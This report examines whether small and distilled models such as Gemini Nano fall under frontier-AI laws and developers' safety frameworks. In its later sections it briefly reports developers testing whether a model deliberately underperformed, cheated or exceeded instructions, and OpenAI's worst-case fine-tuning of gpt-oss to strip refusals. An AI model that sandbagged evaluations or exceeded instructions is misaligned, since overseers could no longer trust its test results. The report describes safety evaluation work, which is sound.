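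Illinois became the third state to enact a frontier AI law on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the three laws as very similar in scope. The main difference is that Illinois is the first to require outside audits. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the audits, and the safety frameworks required of large developers, start a year later.

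Davis Wright Tremaine calls the result a de facto national standard, because companies release their leading models nationwide. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as further signs of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, although the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

### A frontier developer can make models that aren't frontier models

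SB 53 defines the company and the model separately. A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to train one. A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The strictest duties apply to large frontier developers.

Google almost certainly belongs to it. Its parent company, Alphabet, takes in hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Google doesn't publish the training compute of its largest Gemini models, but they compete with models that outside researchers estimate were trained with more than 10^26 operations. Google would have had to train its models far more efficiently than its rivals to stay below the threshold.

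Google's main duties concern its frontier models, not everything it makes. It must publish a framework for managing those models' catastrophic risks, release a report when a new one comes out, and tell California about critical safety incidents. Other duties, such as protecting whistleblowers, apply to the company itself. Google could therefore have to release a report for a new flagship Gemini model but nothing comparable for a new version of Nano. A phone may use a regulated model for requests it sends to Google's servers and an unregulated one for requests it handles itself.

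A company that makes only phone-sized models isn't a frontier developer, however many people use them. Readers can't tell which of a company's models the law covers just from the description "regulated as a frontier developer."

### The federal bill

The FRONTIER Act would create a national version of these rules. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed it on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill has sponsors from both parties but isn't law. Saxena reported in mid-September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), that none of the AI bills approved by committees had reached the House floor. A separate House draft, the Great American AI Act, uses the same compute threshold, according to Maldonado.

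The bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), closely follows California's definition of a frontier model and also counts later fine-tuning. But it sorts developers differently, looking at both revenue and spending on AI over the previous three years:

| Class of developer | Revenue over three years | Spending on AI development over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum |
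| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

With the lower revenue figure, the law would cover a young company that spends heavily before it earns much. A very large developer would also have to let a licensed outside organisation assess how well it manages catastrophic risk. Alphabet would very probably count as a very large developer, but the law would still not cover Nano, because the required safety framework applies to "each frontier model" of the developer.

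The bill would let a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, "increase" the compute threshold by regulation, but not lower it. The official would have to review the threshold at least every two years and decide whether an increase was warranted.

The Under Secretary could raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it, which fits poorly with the instructions for setting it. The Under Secretary must try to cover the models that present catastrophic risk and leave out those that don't, taking into account advances in the efficiency of algorithms and hardware. More efficient hardware makes 10^26 operations cheaper, so more companies pass the threshold, which is a reason to raise it. But more efficient algorithms let a model become dangerous with less compute, and the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold in response. If a future phone model presented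 a catastrophic risk at 10^24 operations, Congress would have to change the law to cover it.

### The June 2026 executive order

A federal executive order of June 2026 defines "covered frontier models" by capability instead of compute. The government identifies these models with a classified test of cyber capability, and developers can voluntarily submit them for government review before release.

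Because the test is secret, nobody outside the process can check whether a model passes. Nano 4 very probably wouldn't pass. On Terminal-Bench Hard, which tests models on difficult tasks at a computer's command line, E4B solved 8% of tasks and E2B 3%, compared with 36% for Gemma 4 31B. The benchmark doesn't test hacking, but a model that fails most command-line tasks is unlikely to be much use for breaking into computer systems.

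Developers would find it harder to train their models to pass or fail a secret test, but the secrecy also gives them less certainty. A company can check a planned model against the 10^26 threshold with simple arithmetic, but under the June order it needs the government to tell it whether the model is covered. That uncertainty is easier to accept in a voluntary programme than it would be in a law with penalties.

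### The European Union's two classes

The EU's AI Act has two classes of model, and each includes models that no American law covers. The wider class is *general-purpose AI models*, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Some of these also fall into the narrower class, general-purpose models *with systemic risk*.

The Act gives no compute figure for the wider class, but the European Commission supplied one in its July 2025 guidelines. A model indicatively belongs to the class if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The figure is only indicative, so a model that used more compute wouldn't qualify if it can only transcribe speech, and a versatile model that used less might.

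Nano can write text, and the Gemma 3n estimate of 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP is above the 10^23 threshold, but the margin is small. With 2.3 billion effective parameters, E2B reaches the threshold only after training on about 7 trillion tokens. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* states that Gemma 3's 4-billion-parameter model was trained on 4 trillion tokens. That comes to 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP, just below the threshold.

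Google's filing is better evidence than the arithmetic. A developer of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training data, and Google's summary for Gemma 4 lists E2B and E4B, so Google seems to accept that models of this size count as general-purpose. This isn't quite conclusive, because the summary is for Gemma rather than Nano, and it covers the whole Gemma 4 family, including larger models that almost certainly qualify.

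The summary wouldn't settle the compute estimate either, because providers filling in the EU's form only report which of three ranges the amount of training text falls into. The top range is anything above 10 trillion tokens.

Shipping inside other products doesn't exclude Nano from the class. Under the Act, a developer that builds its own model into a product it sells in the EU has also placed the model on the market. The developer must then keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish the training summary. Developers of open models are exempt from the first two duties but must still have the copyright policy and publish the summary, which is why an openly released model like Gemma 4 has a summary.

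These duties mostly concern documentation. Heavier duties, such as testing for and reducing severe risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from theft, apply only to models with systemic risk.

A model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer can rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Google does not need to rebut it for Nano, because the model's estimated training compute is about a fortieth of the threshold.

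The Commission can also designate a model below the presumption's threshold of 10^25 after considering seven criteria, including the model's size, benchmark results and number of users. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that the European threshold is therefore sufficient but not necessary, whereas the threshold in Biden's placeholder definition was both. To designate Nano, the Commission would have to find that its capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of a high-impact model, and Nano's test results would not support a finding on capabilities.

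The Commission can also raise or lower the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, whereas the American official in the FRONTIER Act can only raise it. To cover nano-v3 automatically, the Commission would need to cut the threshold almost fortyfold, and the presumption would then apply to many models that are far from the most advanced.

### Do compute thresholds cover the right models?

Maldonado argues that these thresholds have "no strong technical basis" and will fail in two ways. First, they will cover too many models. Maldonado cites Epoch AI's projections of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Developers of models that pose no catastrophic risk would then have to pay for frameworks, audits and reports.

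These numbers count models rather than companies. Many of the 200 will presumably come from the same few developers, which need only one safety framework each. The revenue tests also spare smaller companies the strictest duties. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the state laws as working mainly through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which is a lighter burden than the word "regulation" may suggest. Officials or legislators can also fix this failure fairly easily by raising the threshold.

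The second failure is that thresholds will miss capable models that used little compute. Maldonado lists several ways to make one, including distillation, quantization and pruning, which means removing the parts of a model that contribute least. Reasoning models also get some of their ability from extra computation on each question after training, which a training threshold doesn't count. Nano 4's base models have a reasoning mode.

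Google's own models show how quickly this can happen. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* finds that E2B roughly matches Gemma 3's 27-billion-parameter model, which Google released about a year earlier. E2B is better at mathematics and coding but somewhat worse on tests of broad knowledge. Part of the gain comes from its reasoning mode, which the older model lacked. Training the older model on 14 trillion tokens took about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP. E2B took about 1.5 × 10^23, a fifteenth as much, if Google trained it on 11 trillion tokens, but Google has not published the actual count.

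Larger models test the criticism more seriously. If Gemma 4 31B was also trained on 14 trillion tokens, its training used about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, well below both the American threshold and the EU's presumption. In June 2026 it ranked 43rd on Arena, where people compare models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. That was one place ahead of the thinking version of Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters, and 20 places ahead of the thinking version of DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has nine times as many parameters as Gemma. A regulator worried about open models with strong general abilities could reasonably want to examine it, but on these figures neither threshold would require that.

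The best argument for compute thresholds is that a developer can calculate training compute before training ends, so it knows which duties will apply while it can still change the plan or add safeguards. Capability tests come later, and people disagree about how to run them, such as how hard testers should try to bring out a model's abilities.

Nano illustrates this advantage. Two published numbers for a related model are enough to show that Nano falls short of 10^26 by a factor of several hundred. The estimate doesn't require access to the model, a laboratory or Google's cooperation, and a tenfold error wouldn't change the answer. Capability tests would take much more work to give an equally confident answer, and someone would have to repeat them for every new version.

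But this argument supports using compute to exempt models more than it supports using compute alone to find dangerous ones. A model trained with 3 × 10^23 FLOP is very unlikely to match the best models of its day, because their developers also have good algorithms and hundreds of times as much compute. It could still match the best models of a few years earlier. That matters if those older models had dangerous abilities, which training compute can't show.

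Maldonado wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, to develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. This would deal with both failures, but it carries a legal risk. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes that agencies can update a regulation more quickly than Congress can amend a law, and often know the subject better. But a company can challenge a regulation in court on grounds that aren't available against a statute. If the definition changed every year, companies would have regular opportunities to sue.

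Combining compute thresholds with capability tests seems better than using either alone. A low compute threshold could exempt most models with little effort, and capability tests could then decide which of the rest need close oversight. The EU's system already works somewhat like this, since developers can use evidence of capability to rebut the presumption and the Commission can use it to designate models below 10^25. It is harder to say where the first threshold should be. At 10^24, Nano would be exempt and Gemma 4 31B would probably face testing. At 10^23, officials would have to test phone models too, and would spend much of their time on systems that summarise notifications and correct grammar.

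## Does a model distilled from a frontier model count as one?

A model distilled from a frontier model probably does not count as one under any law now in force. This is still the hardest legal question about Gemini Nano, because Nano's own training run was small but involved much larger models. Google distilled the first Nano from larger Gemini models and very probably used a teacher model for the base of Nano 4 as well. Gemini 3 models also generated some of Gemma 4's training data. If the compute behind those larger models counts toward Nano's total, that total could be hundreds of times higher than the estimate for Nano alone.

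### Three ways to count

Google hasn't published such figures for Nano, but suppose a developer trains a student with 4 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes about 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Suppose also that training the teacher took 10^26 FLOP, and producing the outputs that the student learns from took another 10^22. A regulator could count only the student's training, add the compute that produced the teacher's outputs, or add the teacher's training as well.

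| What the regulator counts | Total (FLOP) | Above 10^23? | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's training | 2.4 × 10^23 | Yes | No | No |
| Student's training and teacher's outputs | 2.5 × 10^23 | Yes | No | No |
| Both, and teacher's training | 1.0025 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes, barely |

With the teacher's training included, the student's own training makes up only about 0.24% of the total.

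The compute needed to produce the teacher's outputs depends heavily on the method. At two operations per parameter for each token, a teacher that uses 100 billion parameters per token needs 10^22 FLOP to generate 50 billion tokens, which would be a modest batch of extra training text. But in the kind of distillation Google described for Gemma 3, the teacher computes probabilities at every position in the student's training text. Over 10 trillion tokens, the same teacher would need 2 × 10^24 FLOP, about eight times as much as the student's own training. A teacher using about 490 billion parameters per token would bring the total for teacher and student to 10^25 FLOP.

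### What the European Commission counts

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count compute differently for each of the EU's thresholds. For the 10^23 threshold, which indicates an ordinary general-purpose model, developers count only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model". For the 10^25 threshold, which creates the presumption of systemic risk, they count cumulative compute, which generally means all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

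Cumulative compute includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training data produced by a model, unless the data is publicly accessible. Discarded outputs count too. If a teacher model generates 100 samples and the developer keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 is included. The compute used to generate Gemini 3 outputs for training Gemma 4 therefore probably counts toward the 10^25 threshold, unless Google made those outputs public.

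Developers need not, however, include the compute used to train the teacher in the cumulative total. The Commission's list of exclusions includes "compute used to train parent model(s) used in distillation", and the parent model is the teacher.

The law firm DLA Piper reads the guidelines the other way, writing in its summary that distilled or quantized versions of models above 10^23 FLOPs "must take into account the FLOPs used in creating the original model". For distillation, this conflicts with the Commission's text at both thresholds. Training the teacher doesn't directly update the student's parameters, so the compute it uses doesn't count toward 10^23, and the Commission expressly excludes it from the count for 10^25. DLA Piper's reading works better for quantization, because a quantized model has the original model's weights, rounded.

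The exclusion covers training the teacher but doesn't mention running it. A teacher's probabilities for a page of human writing aren't obviously "synthetic data", but computing them contributes to the student's capabilities. The safer reading is that this compute counts toward 10^25. A phone-sized model could then cross the threshold if a very large teacher processed all the student's training text. In the example, running the teacher would have to take about 40 times as much compute as training the student. Google is unlikely to have done that for Nano, though it hasn't published the figures that would rule it out.

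Counting the compute used to run the teacher could also matter at the 10^23 threshold. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model falls just short of that threshold on its own training, and adding the compute used to run even a medium-sized teacher would take it over. Whether that compute contributes "directly" to parameter updates is debatable, since the developer uses the teacher's probabilities to calculate each update.

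The final guidelines added the exclusion. The European Commission's April draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), already counted synthetic data but had no exception for teacher models.

No revision in 2026 seems to have changed the rule. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports the same 10^23 criterion. It gives 2026 dates for the guidelines, but the Commission's own text is dated 18 July 2025. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes later answers from the Commission's AI Office that cover modified and fine-tuned models. Neither source mentions a change on distillation.

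The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

### Could Nano legally be the same model as its teacher?

Another passage in the guidelines somewhat supports DLA Piper's conclusion. The Commission says distillation, quantization and merging weights make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, so it interprets "model" broadly. On that reading, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, and anything the same provider later develops from that run is part of the same model, "rather than giving rise to new models".

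If Nano were just a later stage of a flagship Gemini model, the two would legally be one model. Any systemic-risk duties Google had for the flagship would then also apply to Nano, regardless of Nano's own compute.

But Nano doesn't fit that description well. The Commission defines a large pre-training run as the foundational run that builds a model's general capabilities using a large amount of data. A student model trained from scratch on trillions of tokens has had its own such run. In its EU filing, Google also describes Gemma 4 as neither a modification nor a fine-tune of an earlier model.

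The passage fits better when a developer shrinks a finished model, for example by quantizing it or removing some of its parameters. The guidelines also require a developer who builds a student from a teacher's existing weights to count the compute used to train those weights. Two phone models with the same size and abilities could therefore have totals of roughly 10^26 and 10^23 FLOP, because the first was built from its teacher's weights and the second was trained only on its teacher's outputs.

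Under a separate rule, a company that modifies another's model usually takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, that threshold is 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, about 140 times the compute used to train the student in the example. Even if distilling someone else's model counted as modifying it, a phone-sized student would fall far below the threshold.

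### How Google could rebut the presumption

If Nano's total passed 10^25, whether from running a teacher or because a court adopted DLA Piper's reading, Google could still argue that Nano poses no systemic risk. It would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model had met or would meet the threshold, and it could include evidence that Nano's capabilities don't match those of the most advanced models.

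Google would have the burden of proof. The Commission asks for actual or forecast benchmark results and strongly advises developers to add details such as architecture, parameter count and training methods. It compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of the notice. Google could not succeed by arguing that safeguards make a powerful model safe, because the Commission treats safeguards as part of the developer's duty to reduce risk. The duties for systemic risk would still apply while the Commission considers the evidence.

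Nano's benchmark scores should make this an easy case. The Commission also considers how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold, so a total of 10^26 would count against Nano at first. But if nearly all of that compute went into training the teacher, it would be poor evidence of what Nano can do.

### New York's abandoned clause

New York's RAISE Act originally covered some distilled models. The State Senate's text of the act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, defined two kinds of frontier model. The first kind took more than 10^26 operations to train, at a compute cost of more than $100 million. The second was any model "produced by applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model" of the first kind, if the distilled model's compute cost exceeded $5 million. A distilled model could therefore qualify without having its compute added to the original model's.

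Nano might have fallen outside the definition because of the cost floor. On the TPU v6e chips that Google used for Gemma 4's E4B model, training the student in the example would take about 180,000 chip-hours at 40% of peak speed, or about $540,000 at an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour. Running a 100-billion-parameter teacher over all 10 trillion tokens would raise the total to about $5.1 million. Whether Nano met the definition could then have depended on the price of a chip-hour and on whether the teacher's running costs counted.

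The clause also covered only models distilled directly from the main kind of frontier model. If a developer had distilled its largest model into a medium-sized one and then distilled that into a phone model, the phone model would have fallen outside the clause. The act itself applied only to "large developers", so a small company that cheaply distilled a rival's best model would have had no obligations under it. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, large developers were those that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training such models.

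The New York State Senate's first print of the bill defined knowledge distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". Under that wording, Google could have argued that making Nano wasn't knowledge distillation, because Nano is much less capable than a flagship Gemini model. Covering only successful copies seems sensible, but applying the definition would have required testing the models.

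The March 2026 amendments removed the clause, and the closest thing to a stated reason is consistency with California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes earlier last-minute changes to the act as an effort to align it more closely with that law. California's definition doesn't mention distillation, so the same aim would explain the deletion even if nobody in New York's government had objected to covering distilled models.

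### Is distillation a "modification" in California?

California's SB 53 could cover distilled models, depending on how one phrase is read. In Counsel Stack's copy of the law, a model's compute includes its original training run, later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and "other material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If distillation is such a modification, the compute used to train the teacher model could count toward the student's total.

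One can reasonably argue that distillation is one of the "other material modifications." The teacher is a foundation model that comes before the student and gives it some of its abilities. The phrase is also broad, which suggests that legislators wanted to include techniques they hadn't listed. And the rule is meant to prevent developers from splitting up one large training effort, which they could do through distillation.

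The argument against is stronger. Modifying a model means changing it, but distillation leaves the teacher's weights unchanged. Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it. The specific items here, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, both change an existing model's weights, whereas a student like the one in the example starts with new ones. The student also has its own "original training run", so the law's count would naturally begin there.

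New York's legislative history supports this narrower reading, at least for New York. The legislature replaced an express clause on distillation with California's language, and a judge would probably hesitate to read the deleted rule into the new wording. That history is weaker evidence of what California's legislators meant, since they wrote their law separately.

Even on the narrower reading, the compute used to run the teacher might count, because the developer uses it to train the student. But counting it wouldn't bring a phone model's total to 10^26 operations. In the example, the teacher would need to use about 5 trillion parameters per token to reach that total.

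New York's regulators could probably settle the question sooner than California could. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York lets regulators directly make rules on how its act works in practice. California relies on recommendations to the legislature to update its definitions.

### Should a student inherit its teacher's status?

The main argument for counting a distilled model as a frontier model is that its own training compute understates its abilities, because a distilled model learns more from each token than a model trained on text alone. Maldonado writes that distillation and similar methods produce smaller models that inherit much of a larger model's behaviour at a fraction of the cost.

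Developers could also exploit the difference by training a very large teacher, keeping it private and releasing only students that stay below the threshold. California would still require a safety framework covering the teacher, but not a release report on the models the public used.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes distillation as one of several ways to keep a model under a compute threshold that it would have crossed with ordinary training.

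If a student's total includes the compute used to train its teacher, the total mostly measures the teacher. Suppose a teacher trained with 10^26 FLOP has two students, one with 1 billion parameters and one with 100 billion, each trained on 10 trillion tokens. Excluding the compute used to run the teacher, their totals are 1.0006 × 10^26 and 1.06 × 10^26 FLOP. The larger student would normally be much more capable, but its total is only 6% higher. The total also doesn't reflect that a phone-sized student loses much of its teacher's ability.

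Counting a teacher's training compute would also classify many small models as frontier models. All the Gemma 3 models learned by distillation, so if their teacher's training took more than 10^26 operations, even the smallest would have counted. Developers that distill another company's model might not know how much compute its training took. And if teachers count, it is unclear why a teacher's own teacher shouldn't, or how to treat the AI-generated text that developers collect from the public web.

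The loss of general ability doesn't prove that a small model is safe, because a developer could focus distillation on one subject and preserve a dangerous skill while most other abilities decline. Adding the teacher's training compute to the student's wouldn't reveal this, since the total is about the same whatever the student learned, so regulators would have to test the student.

Pistillo and Villalobos propose a compromise: allowing for a compute saving of up to about ten times when a developer reuses a model. Their figure is rough because, as they acknowledge, current estimates of such savings come from experiments that weren't designed to measure them. Multiplying the student's own compute by ten would still reflect the student's size, whereas adding the teacher's training compute would not. Gemma 4 31B, if it had a teacher, would go from an estimated 2.6 × 10^24 to 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP,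 above the EU's presumption threshold. The phone-sized student in the example would reach 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the threshold.

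## Which models do developers' own safety policies cover?

Developers' own safety policies mostly cover their most capable models, so a phone-sized model would rarely get the full set of tests. But the policies are more flexible than the laws. Google can choose to check Gemini Nano for dangerous abilities under its policy, and Anthropic would have to include a similar model in its regular risk reports if it released one.

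A safety framework is a developer's published policy on testing its models for severe risks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and on what it will do if a model crosses a set limit. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with such a policy, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta.

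At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, promised to publish safety frameworks. The Seoul commitments define frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", which is nearly the same wording the UK government used the year before. A phone model would clearly not meet this definition.

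### How a framework selects models

Thorough testing takes a lot of expert time and can involve laboratory studies with human participants, so developers look for a reason before they test a particular model. The model may be the most capable they have made, a large improvement on the last one they tested, or close to a level of ability they have named as dangerous.

Nano will never be Google's most capable model, because Google always has much larger ones. If the comparison is instead with the last model tested, which is normally a flagship, Nano could improve enormously from one generation to the next and still be far below that flagship.

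From October 2024 until early 2026, Anthropic defined the improvement that required new testing as a fourfold rise in "effective compute", meaning training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If the last model tested had used 10^26 FLOP, the next full test would be due at 4 × 10^26. The base of Nano 4 Full, at an estimated 3 × 10^23, would fall short by a factor of about 1,300. Crediting it with ten times as much compute for distillation would reduce that factor to about 130.

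A named danger level, by contrast, depends on what the model can do, not on how it ranks against other models. A phone model that could guide a novice through making a weapon would reach the level even if many other models were better at everything. But nobody would know it had reached the level unless someone tested the model or at least suspected a problem.

Developers can reasonably save effort by testing only their best model, as long as that model is below the danger level. If it can't give dangerous help, a weaker model made in a similar way probably can't either. Once the best model crosses that level, its result no longer shows that the smaller models are safe, and the developer needs other evidence about them.

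### Google's framework

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, defines frontier models partly as those that are trained on a large data set, are quite general, can do a wide range of distinctive tasks and have "high-impact capabilities". The wording closely resembles that of California's law and the EU's AI Act, but Google left out the compute figures.

Google's comparison requires a frontier model's general abilities to "near or exceed those of other Google models". Taken literally, this would include Nano, whose abilities are presumably close to those of the small Gemma 4 models, which are also Google models. Google must mean its most capable models. Even then, the standard compares Google's models only with each other. Google's best model would still meet it if the company fell well behind its competitors. If Google moved far ahead, one of its models might fail the comparison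 despite being more capable than every competitor's.

Google runs a full "critical capability assessment" before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company, though it may make an exception for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. It also tests a later version if that version is meaningfully more capable and the improvement could undermine Google's reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

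To decide whether a later version has improved that much, Google does a quicker check that considers the model's "provenance, size, modality, and performance on general capability benchmarks". Nano's small size would count in its favour. Its provenance could count for or against it, because a model distilled from a dangerous one deserves more attention than a model trained only on ordinary text.

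Under the framework, Google "may" also run the quick check on "models not on the frontier" to see whether they need a full assessment. Nano could therefore get the quick check, but Google doesn't promise to check every small model or to publish the results.

Google's main danger levels concern weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. A model reaches the weapons level when it helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". In April 2026 Google added lower levels for weapons and for loss of human control, where the harm could be significant but not severe. A small model that was becoming dangerous would reach these lower levels first, so they are an improvement for models like Nano, if Google tests those models.

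### OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to any new or updated release with a "plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" that OpenAI's existing safeguards don't address. Its examples include every frontier model OpenAI plans to release and a change in how people can use an existing model, such as letting them download its weights.

OpenAI's policy covers "distilled models with unexpectedly significant increases in capability", so a distilled model like Nano would need testing if it turned out much better than expected. A footnote adds that versions distilled or quantized from a model below the "High" danger level will ordinarily need no extra safety measures.

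This is the argument from stronger to weaker models, and the footnote correctly limits it to students whose teachers haven't crossed the High level. But in September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its Astra model had met the even higher "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A phone model distilled from Astra would very probably be much weaker, but OpenAI couldn't rely on the footnote to show that it was safe.

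The High level for biology and chemistry requires that a model give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. That baseline is fixed, so a danger level defined this way could eventually cover phone models as they improve, even though they will probably never catch up with the flagships of their day.

### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, has the broadest scope of the three. Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that covers "all publicly deployed models". If Anthropic released a small model for phones, the next report would have to cover it, whatever its rank or training compute.

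The report has to give evidence about each covered model's abilities, behaviour and safeguards, but Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together to avoid repetition. So a phone model might get only a brief explanation of why it poses less risk than the larger models in the same report.

Anthropic publishes a separate risk analysis at release only if it determines that a model is "significantly more capable" than any model whose risks it has already publicly analysed. A phone model wouldn't qualify. The policy no longer includes a numerical threshold for "significantly more capable", so the decision depends on Anthropic's judgement.

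### What Google tests in practice

When Google released its flagship Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, Kavukcuoglu (2026) called it "our latest frontier model" in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages. Google assessed whether Argon could help with weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and had independent testers examine it in each area. In the weapons tests, Google also considered whether Argon might have recognised the test or deliberately done badly.

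Google then tested Argon's safeguards, including how well they withstand jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). A long section on loss of control covers cheating, exceeding instructions and the automation of AI research. Google found no significant overall speed-up in its own AI research, though some parts were becoming automated.

These assessments have expanded quickly. In November 2025, Google tested Gemini 3 Pro for the same three kinds of misuse and for its ability to do AI research. Google's approach to misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, was still exploratory.

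Google tests its small open models for different risks. The model card for Gemma 3n, which shares an architecture with nano-v3, describes tests for child safety, stereotyping, and harmful content such as harassment and hate speech. These tests are important for a model that rewrites people's messages, but they don't measure whether it could help someone build a weapon.

Google has sometimes tested its open models for severe risks too. It tested the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 on hacking challenges, persuasion, knowledge about weapons and the ability to copy itself. It tested Gemma 3 mostly with multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear dangers, and concluded that the models knew little about them.

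Google also explained that last test in the Gemma 3 announcement. Thorough testing of more capable models often informs its view of less capable ones, but Gemma 3, though not Google's best model, had improved enough in science and mathematics to justify a separate check. Google could apply the same reasoning to Nano 4, whose smaller base model roughly matches the largest Gemma 3.

Google appears to have published no frontier safety report for any version of Nano. Google (2026) describes testing its models and products at scale and having people try to make them misbehave, so Nano has presumably had some general safety testing. But outsiders can't tell whether Google ran even the quick check for severe risks. The tests on Gemma are useful indirect evidence, especially for Nano 4, which is built on Gemma 4, but further training can change what a model will do.

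In 2025, a Google spokesperson told Fortune that Google would release a fuller safety report "once per model family". One AI governance expert worried that Google would then stop publishing separate results for versions tuned for tasks such as coding or cybersecurity, which can behave quite differently from the original model. This concern is weaker for Nano, whose usual tasks are summarising and proofreading. But readers would learn little about a small, separately trained model from a report on its family's flagship, except that the small model is probably less capable.

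### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran a more demanding test on a downloadable model. In August 2025 it released the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which have about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. The smaller was meant for computers with 16 GB of memory, so even that model was large for a phone.

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further, and a little training may stop it from refusing dangerous requests. Tests of the original model can therefore understate the risk. OpenAI's framework already called for evaluators to try fine-tuning a model if its weights were going to be public.

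*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers took the role of a well-equipped attacker and tried to make gpt-oss-120b as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they used reinforcement learning to train it on tasks related to creating threats, and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking puzzles in a coding environment where it could run commands.

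Even after this training, the model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the High danger level in both areas. Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with other open models and found that it might add slightly to the biological abilities already available, but wouldn't advance them much. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release both models.

OpenAI simulated the attack on the larger model. It is reasonable to expect the smaller model from the same family to be less dangerous after similar training. This is again an argument from a stronger model to a weaker one, but it is sound here because the stronger model stayed below the danger level even with its refusals removed. Google could do the same for its phone models by testing the largest Gemma 4 model this way and publishing the result.

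The comparison with o3 was easy to interpret because o3 was below the High level. A comparison with OpenAI's later models would be less reassuring. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains that OpenAI has treated some models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. A future open model that performed slightly worse than one of those might still be dangerous, so OpenAI would have to measure it against the threshold itself.

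### How developers' rules differ from the law

Most developers' safety policies use triggers based on capability, and many of these compare a model with the developer's other models. Most statutes instead use a fixed amount of training compute. OpenAI now has a document for each approach. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* takes its scope from Californian and European law, while its *Preparedness Framework* doesn't depend on legal compute thresholds.

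The two documents also define severe harm differently. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The legal framework uses California's figures of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The voluntary policy can cover smaller models than the law does, but it sets a much higher threshold for severe harm.

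An OpenAI model trained with 3 × 10^23 FLOP would normally fall outside both OpenAI's voluntary framework and the main compute thresholds. If it unexpectedly became good at designing pathogens, the framework would cover it, but the thresholds still wouldn't. Conversely, a Google model trained with more than 10^26 operations remains a frontier model under California's law, but Google could stop treating it as one once its newer models were much more capable.

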